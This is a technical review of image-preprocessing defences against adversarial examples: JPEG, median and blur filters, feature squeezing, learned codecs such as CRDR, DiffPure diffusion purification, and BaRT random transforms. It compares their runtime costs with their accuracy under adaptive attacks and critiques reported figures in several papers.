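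The quality setting, from 1 to 100, scales all the step sizes together. In the widely used libjpeg software, a step of 40 at quality 50 becomes 20 at quality 75 and 80 at quality 25. Finer patterns generally get larger steps, so JPEG most strongly suppresses rapid pixel-to-pixel variation, which perturbations tend to contain when they aren't designed to survive compression.

JPEG with quantisation steps of 40 or 80 protects against perturbations made without JPEG in mind, but an attacker who plans for it can get changes through. If an attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves the 64 brightness values of a block up or down by 8 in no particular pattern, a typical coefficient moves by about 8, and rounding at a step of 40 removes most such changes. If the attacker instead matches the signs to one wave pattern, that pattern's coefficient moves by between 53 and 64. No coefficient is ever more than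 20 from a rounding edge at a step of 40, or more than 40 at a step of 80, so the attacker can always push the chosen one across.

### Milliseconds spent and images recovered

Mukta and colleagues measured how long the defences take and how much they help. They took 500 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and used them to test three networks against FGSM attacks that didn't take the defences into account. They tried six defences: JPEG, a blur followed by JPEG, and the four filters other than total variation denoising.

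The filters add almost no time to classification. On the CPU tested, bit-depth reduction took 0.02 ms per image, blur 0.15 ms and JPEG 0.74 ms, while a single classification took 390 ms with MobileNetV2, about 404 ms with EfficientNetB0 and 844 ms with ResNet50. Even JPEG, the slowest of these filters, increases the time per image by a factor of only 1.002 when used with MobileNetV2, the fastest network.

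JPEG compression takes up a larger share of the processing time on a graphics card. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, timed ResNet50 on an Nvidia RTX 3090 at 5 ms per image without a defence and 8 ms with JPEG, an overhead factor of roughly 1.5. Both times are averages over 3,925 images, so they do not establish the latency of any one image. They also used a differentiable version of JPEG, which is slower to compute and which a deployed system would not need. Mukta and colleagues give no time for median filtering, but the designers of SHIELD, a defence that combines JPEG with several networks, timed median filtering, total variation denoising and JPEG.

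The benefit was much less impressive. The table gives recovery rates for the best setting of each defence at the smallest budget, an ε of 0.001. The recovery rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network labelled correctly after filtering. The last column gives EfficientNetB0's accuracy on unaltered images after the same filter, which was 100% before filtering.

| Defence | ResNet50 recovery | MobileNetV2 recovery | EfficientNetB0 recovery | EfficientNetB0 clean accuracy |
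|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour | 52.23% | 16.30% | 0.20% | 57.0% |
| Blur (σ = 1), then JPEG (quality 75) | 31.21% | 25.99% | 0.00% | 78.8% |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% | 63.2% |
| Median, 5 by 5 | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0.00% | 55.2% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.08% | 18.28% | 0.60% | 80.4% |
| Half size and back | 15.71% | 5.51% | 0.40% | 73.4% |

At larger budgets, MobileNetV2's recovery fell below 9% with every defence. Mukta and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the design of the two smaller networks, which use depthwise-separable convolutions. These reduce computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels. They argue that this design keeps the network wrong even after a filter has weakened the perturbation, and recommend treating preprocessing alone as no protection for such networks.

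The table's comparison between networks is less reliable than it appears, because the same ε did not produce the same change in the images. Mukta and colleagues also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure in decibels of how close two images are. It was 26.28 dB both for ResNet50 at an ε of 0.05 and for MobileNetV2 at 0.1, which corresponds to a typical change of about 12 levels. A given ε therefore allowed roughly twice the change on ResNet50. At 0.001 the PSNR was 51.16 dB for both networks, the value expected if half of the pixel values change by one full level and the rest stay the same. The software probably dropped the fractions when it converted the images to 8-bit values. If the networks received those images, the real change was several times the stated ε.

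EfficientNetB0 has a worse problem, because its PSNR was 4.56 dB at every budget, a typical error of 59% of the full brightness range. A picture that far from the original would hardly be recognisable. Mukta and colleagues attribute the figure to the network's internal rescaling of its input. They exclude it from their comparison of image quality but keep the recovery rates. They checked that each filter changed the pixels, but that doesn't show whether the attacked image was intact before filtering. If a scaling error had already ruined it, the attack would succeed almost every time at every budget and no filter would help, which matches the reported results. The EfficientNetB0 result is weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

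Xu and colleagues had already tested filters on a MobileNet, the depthwise-separable predecessor of MobileNetV2, although Mukta and colleagues state that earlier studies tested them only on other designs. The filters did little against FGSM on this ImageNet classifier too. On 100 attacked images per method, 4-bit colour raised accuracy from 1% to 5%, and a 2 by 2 median filter raised it to 22%. But against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, the same two filters raised accuracy from 10% to 84% and 81% respectively. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 69.7% to 68.0% with 4-bit colour and to 65.4% with the median filter.

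These results contradict an argument that Mukta and colleagues rely on, that FGSM is the weakest attack and anything stronger must do more damage. The argument holds if the attacker knows the filter, but otherwise a more refined attack may do less damage than FGSM, because a perturbation that only just fools the network is easy to undo. FGSM uses the full perturbation allowed on every image, which leaves more margin.

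### Feature squeezing, and what it costs in model runs

Xu and colleagues did not recommend any single filter as a defence. They used the filters, or "squeezers", to detect adversarial examples. If p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to each class, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the squeezers, the detector computes

score = maxₖ ‖p(x) − p(sₖ(x))‖₁.

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, so each distance runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, and after the image passes through a median filter it gives "dog" 0.2 and "cat" 0.8. The distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The operator sets the alarm threshold using only unaltered images.

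The method needs squeezers that change the network's answer on adversarial examples but leave its answer on ordinary images nearly unchanged. For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues chose three: 5-bit colour, a 2 by 2 median filter and non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area of the picture. Their threshold was 1.2128.

With three squeezers, the network runs four times on each image, once on the original and once on each squeezed version. On the CPU that Mukta and colleagues used, MobileNetV2 would take about 1,560 ms instead of 390 ms, plus the time for the filters. A GPU can process the four versions as a small batch, which should take less than four times as long as a single image. On either processor, the extra runs may add more time than the filters, which need little computation.

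The detector caught 85.9% of the successful adversarial examples from nine attacks that were not designed to evade it, but only 43.4% of those made with FGSM. It also raised false alarms on 8.33% of unaltered images, though the threshold was meant to keep them under 5%. On a camera taking 30 pictures a second, that rate would mean 2.5 false alarms every second.

He et al. built an attack that fools the network while keeping the detector's score under the threshold, and reported success on every handwritten digit they tried. Xu et al. reran the attack against a newer version of their detector with a much lower threshold, and its success rate dropped to 68%. When they then clipped each finished perturbation to a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1%. That last test overstates the detector's strength, because an attacker limited to 0.3 would plan for that limit from the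 start instead of making a larger perturbation and having it trimmed afterwards.

Xu and colleagues also tried randomising the cutoff they used to convert digits to pure black and white, so that the attacker wouldn't know its exact value. This reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68%, with a fixed cutoff, to 17%. The rate rose to 46.5% when the attacker targeted three likely cutoffs at once, though many of the resulting digits looked wrong.

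### Can failed filters serve as detectors?

Mukta and colleagues propose a version of feature squeezing for the networks on which their filters failed. The system would classify each image before and after filtering, and reject it if the distance between the two outputs exceeds a threshold. They argue that filtering "consistently disrupts clean predictions while leaving adversarial predictions largely unchanged", and describe the difference between the two effects as the detection signal.

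This reasoning contradicts the rule it is meant to support, which flags images whose output changes. The 5 by 5 median filter on EfficientNetB0, which shows the largest gap, made the network mislabel 224 of the 500 unaltered images. If the outputs on adversarial examples really stayed the same, the detector would tend to reject those 224 unaltered images and accept every adversarial one. Flagging images whose output does not change would also fail, because the network kept the correct label on the other 276 unaltered images and the detector would flag them.

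The data also do not establish that adversarial outputs stayed the same, because Mukta and colleagues measured how often the network returned to the true label. Suppose an adversarial picture of a dog gets the label "toaster" before filtering and "kettle" after it. The recovery rate counts this as a failure, even though the output changed and a detector could have noticed. The recovery rate could therefore be zero whether filtering changed every output or none. Testing the proposal requires the distance between the outputs before and after filtering for each attacked and unaltered image, but the paper reports accuracy instead.

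Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that a filter makes a poor detector if it greatly changes the classifier's predictions on clean images. The detector measures the distance between the predictions with and without the filter, and the operator must set the threshold above the distances typical of clean images to limit false alarms. With 1-bit colour on ImageNet, the threshold had to be 1.9942, almost the maximum of 2, and the detector caught 8.3% of adversarial examples. The gentler 2 by 2 median filter allowed a threshold of 1.1472 and caught 81.6%.

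The proposal also takes longer to run than its description implies. Mukta and colleagues give the overhead as under 1 ms per image, but that covers the filter and not the second run of the network. Including the second run about doubles the running time, adding 390 to 844 ms on their processor. They do say that the method still needs proper testing, including against an attacker who deliberately keeps the distance small.

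### How attackers learned to differentiate JPEG

JPEG looked promising at first. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats restored accuracy under FGSM and its iterated version, and that JPEG2000 did better, especially at high compression. *Feature Distillation* (2018) redesigned JPEG's quantisation to remove perturbations while keeping the detail a network needs. The method could process existing JPEG files or be built into a camera's compression, where it would replace a step the camera already performs.

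In 2017, Shin and Song showed how an attacker could compute gradients through JPEG compression, and their method removed most of JPEG's advantage. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reported that standard JPEG did not stop newer attacks.

Rounding is the only serious obstacle to computing a gradient through JPEG, because the colour conversion and the DCT are weighted sums with exact gradients. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) alters photographs to stop people from training deepfake generators on them. It in effect applies BPDA to the rounding alone, treating it as the identity in the backward pass, and keeps the exact gradients of the other steps.

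Another approach replaces rounding with a curve that resembles it:

r(u) = round(u) + (u − round(u))³.

Here u is the coefficient divided by its step size. For the coefficient of 12 with a step of 40, u is 0.30, and the curve has a value of 0.027 and a slope of 0.27. At 18, close to the rounding edge, the slope is 0.61. The attacker can therefore use the slope to find which coefficients are easiest to push over an edge, which true rounding would hide. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* compared this cubic curve with a competing approximation on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found the cubic curve closer to real rounding at every quality setting.

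Räber and colleagues' *Human Aligned Compression* shows that JPEG protects a classifier much less when the attacker computes gradients through the compression. They put JPEG at quality 25 in front of ResNet50 and attacked it on the ten-class Imagenette with ten-step iterated FGSM, at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 99% when the attacker ignored JPEG and 28% when the gradients included it. For a vision transformer, the figures were 90% and 11%. Changing the quality setting did not help much. At 8/255, the best settings for ResNet50 left accuracy at only about 20%.

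On the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, JPEG does worse. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues report that ResNet50 has an accuracy of 70.30% on clean images when the images are first compressed with JPEG, about ten percentage points lower than without compression. They then attacked this combination of JPEG and ResNet50 in several ways.

| Attack on JPEG and ResNet50 | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
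|---|---|---|
| PGD that ignores JPEG, 10 steps | 65.68% | 60.76% |
| Identity in place of the whole of JPEG, 10 steps | 18.70% | 10.01% |
| Differentiable JPEG, 10 steps | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Network trained to imitate JPEG, 100 steps | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| Differentiable JPEG, 400 steps | 0.26% | 0.02% |

The paper's headline figures for JPEG under adaptive attack, 5.19% and 0.24%, come from the imitation network. These are grey-box results by the paper's own definition, because the attacker can run JPEG but not differentiate it, though people may quote them as white-box. Only the two attacks that use differentiable JPEG are strictly white-box. They look weaker than the imitation network, but they ran for only ten steps while it had 100. With 400 steps, the white-box attack left one of 5,000 sampled images correctly classified at 8/255.

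The first row is hard to reconcile with Mukta and colleagues' figures. Against PGD at 4/255, JPEG kept 65.68% accuracy out of a possible 70.30%, while Mukta and colleagues recovered only 22.08% of images on the same type of network, even though the perturbation was far smaller. The two ResNet50s were trained differently, the attacks differed, and the JPEG quality probably did too. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the gap. JPEG clearly fails against an attacker who knows it is in use, but how much it helps against one who doesn't know remains uncertain.

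Compressing the picture repeatedly adds little protection. *Human Aligned Compression* recommended several rounds in sequence as a stronger defence, and *Keep It Real* tested the idea with fifty rounds of JPEG. At 8/255, accuracy was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all fifty rounds, because the repeated rounding masked the gradient. Accuracy fell to 7.10% when the attacker computed gradients through a single round and used the result against all fifty. One round of JPEG, attacked in the same way, left accuracy at 5.50%, so the other forty-nine rounds added 1.6 percentage points.

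## Do learned codecs and generative purifiers justify their extra time?

JPEG processes every picture by the same fixed rules. A learned codec replaces most of those rules with neural networks, and training on photographs determines which details they keep. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the picture, then rebuilds it with a network that can also generate pictures from scratch. In both cases the classifier should receive a picture that looks like an ordinary photograph, without the blocks and blurs that a filter leaves.

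### Inside a learned codec

*NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud et al., 2026), a test suite for learned codecs, describes their usual design. An encoder network E turns the image x into a compact array of numbers, the latent y = E(x). Quantisation rounds the latent to ŷ = Q(y), and a decoder network G produces a new image, x̂ = G(ŷ). A codec normally packs ŷ into a small file, but a defence does not need the file, so it can pass ŷ straight to the decoder.

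Räber and colleagues give the quantity that training drives down:

loss = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism.

The rate is the estimated number of bits in the file. Distortion measures how far each output is from its original. Realism measures how closely the outputs as a group resemble natural photographs, without comparing each output to its original. The constants λ and β weight distortion and realism.

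A codec with too few bits to store every blade of grass in a lawn gets the lowest distortion by rendering the lawn as smooth green, which is never far wrong at any pixel. If training also rewards realism, the codec renders blades of grass, though not the ones in the photograph. Räber and colleagues argue that this helps a classifier because the picture stays close to those the classifier learned from, and because invented detail replaces the fine detail that carried the perturbation.

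The main example is CRDR, a codec whose adjustable β lets the same network produce smooth or realistic pictures. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, CRDR took 1.5 seconds for 100 images and the ResNet50 classifier took 0.5 seconds, for a total of 2 seconds and an overhead factor of 4 relative to the classifier alone. A diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim took over 60 minutes for 100 images on the same type of card, an overhead factor of more than 7,200.

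These are times for a set of images, not latencies. They average 20 ms per image for CRDR and the classifier, and over 36 seconds per image for the diffusion method. CRDR and the classifier would probably take more than 20 ms on an image processed by itself.

The number of parameters in a codec does not reliably predict its speed. Bychkov and colleagues found that HiFiC, the codec with the most parameters in their comparison, was among the fastest, while several medium-sized codecs were slow. They attribute the difference to design features such as attention layers and loops that code the latent piece by piece. JPEG AI, the first standard for learned compression, was among the slowest. Its peak memory use was 3 to 4 GB, while the simplest learned codecs used well under 1 GB.

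### Does realism make a codec harder to attack?

Räber and colleagues placed codecs in front of ResNet50, which classifies 80.64% of ImageNet images correctly without one. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with each codec under the most effective adaptive attack they tried on it.

| Codec | Realism | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | low | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
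| HiFiC | high | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| ELIC | low | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| MRIC | low | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC | high | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR | low | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% | 2.96% |
| CRDR | high | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

(The paper's summary gives 4.10% for low-realism CRDR at 16/255, but its detailed results include an attack that left 2.96%.)

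High realism goes with higher robust accuracy in every pair, but some pairs are more informative than others. Hyperprior and HiFiC differ in realism, but probably also in how much they alter a picture. Hyperprior lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images by only two percentage points, and an attacker who ignores it still reduces accuracy to 48.76% at 4/255. It seems to let much of the perturbation through, which would leave it vulnerable at any level of realism. MRIC and CRDR are better tests because each is a single network with an adjustable setting. Räber and colleagues used fewer attack methods on MRIC than on CRDR, so MRIC's higher scores do not show that it is the stronger defence.

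Part of CRDR's gain comes from repairing the damage that compression causes, as high realism raises clean accuracy from 46% to 62%. High realism also helps under attack. At 8/255, the classifier still correctly classifies 34% of the images it would get right without an attack, compared with 19% at low realism.

Most of these figures come from white-box attacks that ran for only ten steps. Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks on CRDR, using 5,000 images.

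| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 | Low realism, 16/255 | High realism, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% | 3.84% | 13.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% | 0.38% | 2.54% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% | 0.26% | 1.30% |

At 8/255, the share of images that high-realism CRDR protects drops from about one in four to about one in fifteen. Its accuracy was still falling when the attack ended, from 7.46% after 200 steps to 6.46% after 400, so a longer attack might lower it further. JPEG retains almost no accuracy under the same 400-step attack, but it takes less time and reduces the classifier's clean accuracy less.

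Räber and colleagues claim that the advantage of high realism does not come from gradient masking. Hyperprior is an example of a learned codec that does mask gradients. After ten steps of white-box PGD at 4/255, its accuracy was 78.84%, slightly above its clean accuracy. Replacing the codec's gradient with random numbers made no real difference, so the gradient had been useless to the attacker. BPDA with a trained substitute then cut accuracy to 0.98%.

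CRDR does not behave like this, because attacks that use its true gradients work well and work better with more steps. Räber and colleagues also measured how much the loss varies around an attacked image, and found a standard deviation of 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. The codec makes the loss vary about six times as much, which suggests some masking, but greater realism does not increase the variation.

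Another of their experiments suggests that realism does add a little masking. An attacker can compute gradients with CRDR at one realism setting and use them against another. The low-realism version was most vulnerable to its own gradients, but at 8/255 the high-realism version kept 24.32% accuracy against its own gradients and 21.18% against gradients from a much lower setting. If realism masked nothing, each version's own gradients should have worked best. The difference is only about three percentage points, though, and high realism is still more than 12 points more accurate than low realism under the better attack.

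Räber and colleagues report a further sign of gradient masking, but it is probably an artefact of unequal step counts. At 16/255, BPDA with a trained substitute reduced the accuracy of high-realism CRDR to 7.98% in 100 steps, while an attack using the true gradients reduced it to 13.93% in 10 steps. With 100 steps, the true-gradient attack reduced it to 2.54%.

Bychkov and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about realism, ranking generative codecs, including HiFiC, among the most vulnerable and the simple hyperprior codecs among the most resilient. However, their attacks aim to make the decoded picture look as different as possible, regardless of its label. An attack can change the grass that a codec invents without turning a dog into a cat. When Räber and colleagues attacked HiFiC purely to distort its output, at 4/255, ResNet50 still classified 59.20% of images correctly,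 compared with 61.53% without an attack. Bychkov and colleagues also found that attacks on the codec usually had little effect on classification. Their ranking partly reflects size, since larger codecs tended to be more vulnerable and the generative ones were often large.

### How DiffPure adds noise and removes it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) presents *DiffPure*, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove random noise from photographs. To generate a picture, such a model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over 1,000 steps. DiffPure instead adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture it has to clean and runs only the last part of the process.

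Adding the noise takes a single calculation:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n.

Here x is the image, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as noise increases. The setting t* determines how far along the full schedule to go. According to *LightPure* (2024), a purifier for mobile devices, 7.5% to 15% of the schedule is enough, depending on the dataset.

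With a common schedule, a is about 0.79 at t* = 0.15. The noise then has a typical size of 59 levels on the 0–255 scale, while a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to about 7. A person would not be able to see the perturbation under that much noise.

The attack would still affect a classifier after the noise was added. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, an 8/255 attack lowered the score by 4.72. Noise at t* = 0.15 would typically move that score by only 0.09, because its random shifts mostly cancel out. The attack, slightly shrunk, would still lower it by about 4.2. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the rebuilding, in which the network replaces faint patterns with ones it has learned are typical of photographs. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) similarly argues that purification should work only as well as the generative model captures what natural images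 look like.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) writes each rebuilding step as a random draw:

xₜ₋₁ ~ N(μ(xₜ, t), Σ(xₜ, t)).

The network calculates μ, a slightly cleaner version of the current image. The next image is sampled from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each pass needs the result of the previous one, so processors cannot split the passes for one image between them. The total time is close to the number of passes multiplied by the time per pass.

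More noise therefore takes more time, and it also removes more of the original picture. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports that DiffPure sometimes changes what an image shows. The paper's alternative adds no noise and steers each step towards pictures that the classifier labels with confidence. It needs a gradient from the classifier at every step, so it is slower than DiffPure. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* describes another variant, which starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. This variant has to run the whole schedule, so it would need several times as many passes as DiffPure.

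### From 0.3 to 17 seconds for the same method

The DiffPure paper timed single images on an Nvidia V100 and found that the time rose linearly with t*. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), which proposes a much lighter defence, found the same on ImageNet with ResNet50. The number of passes and the noise level below assume the usual 1,000-step schedule.

| t* | Passes | Typical noise, in levels | Time per image | Time per pass |
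|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 22 | 5.52 s | 0.110 s |
| 0.10 | 100 | 41 | 11.06 s | 0.111 s |
| 0.15 | 150 | 59 | 17.07 s | 0.114 s |

DiffPure also needed about 7 GB of GPU memory at every setting, since every pass uses the same network.

Bychkov and colleagues report 306.75 ms for DiffPure, about a fifty-sixth of the longest time in the table, even though their 768 by 512 images have nearly eight times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image. They used an Nvidia A100, a fast data-centre card, while Guesmi and Shafique do not name theirs. But if the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the A100 would have to be over 400 times faster than the unnamed card to account for the gap, and no plausible difference between two modern cards is that large.

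The most likely explanation is that the two groups ran different amounts of computation and called both DiffPure. Bychkov and colleagues do not state t*, the number of passes or the diffusion network they used. At 0.11 seconds per pass, 306.75 ms allows fewer than three passes. They may have used far fewer steps, a smaller network or downscaled images. A published time for DiffPure means little without those details, and combining the 0.3 seconds from one paper with the robust accuracy from another would be misleading.

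### What the seconds buy

DiffPure protects well against attackers who do not know about it, but much less well against those who account for its randomness. Guesmi and Shafique tested it at t* = 0.15 in front of a ResNet-v2 classifier, where accuracy on clean images was 67.79%. PGD at 4/255, computed on the classifier alone, reduced accuracy to 65.43%. When the attack used EOT to account for DiffPure's randomness, accuracy fell to 36.43%.

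Even 36.43% may be too high. Accuracy was 40.93% under AutoAttack with EOT, which should be at least as strong as plain PGD, so at least one of the attacks was not working properly. Guesmi and Shafique also wanted to combine BPDA with EOT but ran out of memory for the gradients, because storing every intermediate result of 150 passes takes far more memory than running them. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which introduced DiffPure, avoids this problem with the adjoint method, which recalculates the intermediate results during the backward pass. The paper reported better robustness than adversarial training, but DiffPure's accuracy was much lower under a later attack by Lee and Kim.

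In the ImageNet figures that Räber and colleagues collected at 4/255, DiffPure kept 38.71% accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack, and Lee and Kim's own purifier kept 42.15%. High-realism CRDR kept 35.88% under ten steps of PGD. On these numbers, the diffusion methods gain three to six percentage points over CRDR, a codec that takes about 15 ms per image. DiffPure has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, with 75.48% compared with 61.72% for CRDR.

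However, the robust accuracies have not been tested equally well. CRDR's accuracy fell to 19.22% when the attack ran for 400 steps, but the diffusion methods have not faced an equally thorough attack in this comparison. Lee and Kim tested their purifier with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, not with one designed for their own method.

Räber and colleagues first attacked Lee and Kim's purifier through a U-Net trained to imitate it, as they had with the codecs. On 100 images, accuracy was 68.0% without the attack and 69.0% with it at 8/255, so the attack failed. The purifier produces a visibly different image on each run, and the U-Net probably could not reproduce that variation. The diffusion experiments took over 2,000 GPU hours in total.

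They then cut the purifier to nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute gradients through all of them, and ran 100 iterations of PGD with EOT at 8/255. Of 64 images that the system had classified correctly before the attack, an average of 28.1% were still classified correctly over the second half of the iterations. Multiplying this by the clean accuracy of 70.7% gives a robust accuracy of 19.9%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. High-realism CRDR had an accuracy of 8.86% under 100 steps of PGD at the same budget.

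The nine-step purifier therefore appears somewhat more robust than CRDR, though four out of five attacked images are still misclassified. The attack took two days on two A100 cards, at a rate of 16 images per card per day. Most of the uncertainty about diffusion purifiers comes from how long such attacks take. The purifiers' long runtime makes them impractical to deploy, and it has also kept researchers from running the kind of tests that broke other defences.

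### Slow defences before diffusion

Earlier slow defences have had that testing. Croce and colleagues attacked nine test-time defences, dating from 2020 to 2022, on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the underlying classifier's accuracy without the defence. The figures are for perturbations of 8/255, except those for closed-loop control, which are for 2/255.

| Defence | Inference time | Reported accuracy | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone |
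|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising layer (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Single learned gradient step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Hedge defence | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive denoising (ADP) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
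| Contrastive reversal | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences made a robust classifier slightly worse. The slowest multiplied the running time by 518 and gained 3.7 percentage points. It tried eleven sizes of correction, with five optimisation steps for each, and kept the correction for which the results on two altered copies of the image matched most closely. Croce and colleagues defeated it by averaging the gradients at the intermediate images, which pushed every stage of the correction towards a wrong label.

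The anti-adversary defence cannot correct a wrong label, because it adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in whichever label it has already chosen. The inflated confidence flattened the loss, which stopped attacks that rely on the classifier's scores. Under an attack that uses only the final label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

ADP is the exception, and also the method most similar to DiffPure. It adds noise to ten copies of the image, cleans each with a generative model and averages the classifier's outputs. That takes 200 passes through the generative model and ten through the classifier. Its designers reported 69.71% accuracy under an attack that used BPDA. Croce and colleagues noticed that exact gradients were available, averaged 200 of them at each step and cut accuracy to 33.7%. Without ADP, the classifier had no robustness. Rebuilding the image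 with a generative model therefore improved robustness far more than any of the other eight methods did, but few systems could spare the time it takes.

### Fewer passes and smaller networks

Each pass of a diffusion purifier takes about the same time, so the obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer passes. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) does this by distillation, training a new network to do in one step what the original does in many. At the speed Guesmi and Shafique measured, nine passes would take about 1 second and one pass about 0.11 seconds. By 2025, diffusion purifiers for ImageNet took about a second per image. Even 0.11 seconds is long compared with the 5 ms average of one classifier, although the two times come from different set-ups.

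Purifiers that use fewer passes are also easier to attack. Räber and colleagues could compute exact gradients through their diffusion purifier only after reducing it to nine steps. A one-step purifier would not need this reduction and would be about as easy to attack as a learned codec. Räber and colleagues note that faster purifiers, such as the one in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, could make large-scale tests possible, but that its designers had not released the trained network.

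Some purifiers, such as DISCO and MPRNet, don't use repeated denoising. DISCO extracts features for every pixel and rebuilds each pixel from its neighbours' features. MPRNet is a general network that restores images in several stages. Bychkov and colleagues timed DISCO at 172.93 ms and MPRNet at 52.26 ms on an A100 with 768 by 512 pixel images. If the time is proportional to the number of pixels, a 224 by 224 image would take about 22 ms with DISCO and about 7 ms with MPRNet, both in the same range as CRDR.

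Bychkov and colleagues tested nine defences in front of learned codecs, against attacks adapted to each defence. DISCO preserved image quality best on average, while DiffPure gave more consistent results but took nearly twice as long. This is encouraging for single-pass purifiers such as DISCO, but the attacks aimed to degrade the codec's output images, so the results are little evidence of whether a classifier behind DISCO would still assign the right label.

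Super-resolution networks, which learn to turn a small picture into a sharp larger one, are an even smaller option for devices such as cameras and phones. As a defence, they are a learned version of the filter that halves a picture and enlarges it again. Shrinking the picture discards fine detail, and the network replaces it with plausible detail.

How much a super-resolution defence increases total computation depends on the classifier. A super-resolution network that applies 10,000 weights at each pixel of a 224 by 224 image needs about 0.5 billion multiplications. ResNet50 needs about 4 billion, so the defence adds about an eighth to the computation. MobileNetV2, a more likely choice for a small device, needs only about 0.3 billion, so the defence takes more computation than the classifier.

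The size of the output matters even more. A network that doubles the width and height gives the classifier four times as many pixels, so a convolutional classifier takes about four times as long. On the CPU where Mukta and colleagues timed MobileNetV2 at 390 ms, that would be roughly 1.6 seconds. Halving the image's width and height first avoids this, because the classifier then receives an image of the usual size. The super-resolution network also works on a quarter of the pixels, which cuts its computation to 0.13 billion multiplications.

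Small super-resolution networks are usually deterministic and built from convolutions and other operations with usable gradients. An attacker who has a copy can run ordinary PGD through the network and the classifier together, without BPDA or EOT. Each step takes so little computation that a 400-step attack on thousands of images is practical, so there is little reason to test a super-resolution defence only against attacks on the bare classifier.

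## Does combining many transformations help?

An attacker who knows which filter a system uses can design a perturbation to get past it. If the system picks several operations at random for every image, the attacker needs a perturbation that works whatever the system picks. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) built a defence called BaRT on this idea in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They accepted that each operation was weak alone but expected a large random combination to be strong.

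BaRT has a pool of 25 operations in ten groups. They include JPEG compression, added noise, a whirlpool-like swirl, changes of colour and contrast, and seven kinds of blurring or denoising. For each image, the system takes four steps:

1. It draws k of the groups, for instance five, and one operation from each.
2. It puts the operations in a random order.
3. It draws the settings of each operation at random, such as a JPEG quality between 55 and 95.
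4. It applies the operations one after another and classifies the result.

The results can look very unlike ordinary photographs, so BaRT's designers also retrained the classifier on images that had been through random chains.

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the original results for ResNet50 on ImageNet. BaRT reduced clean accuracy from 76% to 65%. Under PGD attack, it raised accuracy from 0% to 16% with five operations and 36% with ten. The designers claimed a 24-fold improvement over an adversarially trained network, which kept only 1.5% accuracy, but that network had been trained against FGSM, not PGD.

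### Counting the chains

The system draws five of the ten groups in order, without repeats, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 possible sequences. Counting the separate operations within each group raises the number to about 1.5 million, and the random settings make it practically unlimited.

The same perturbation can fool the classifier under thousands of chains of transformations, so a huge number of possible chains doesn't protect it the way a huge number of possible passwords protects an account, where a nearly correct guess is useless. Many chains change an image in nearly the same way, and all of them must leave it recognisable. With EOT, the attacker needs only the average gradient over a sample of chains. The error in that average depends on how much the gradients disagree and how many the attacker samples, but hardly at all on how many chains exist, just as a poll of 1,000 people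 is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

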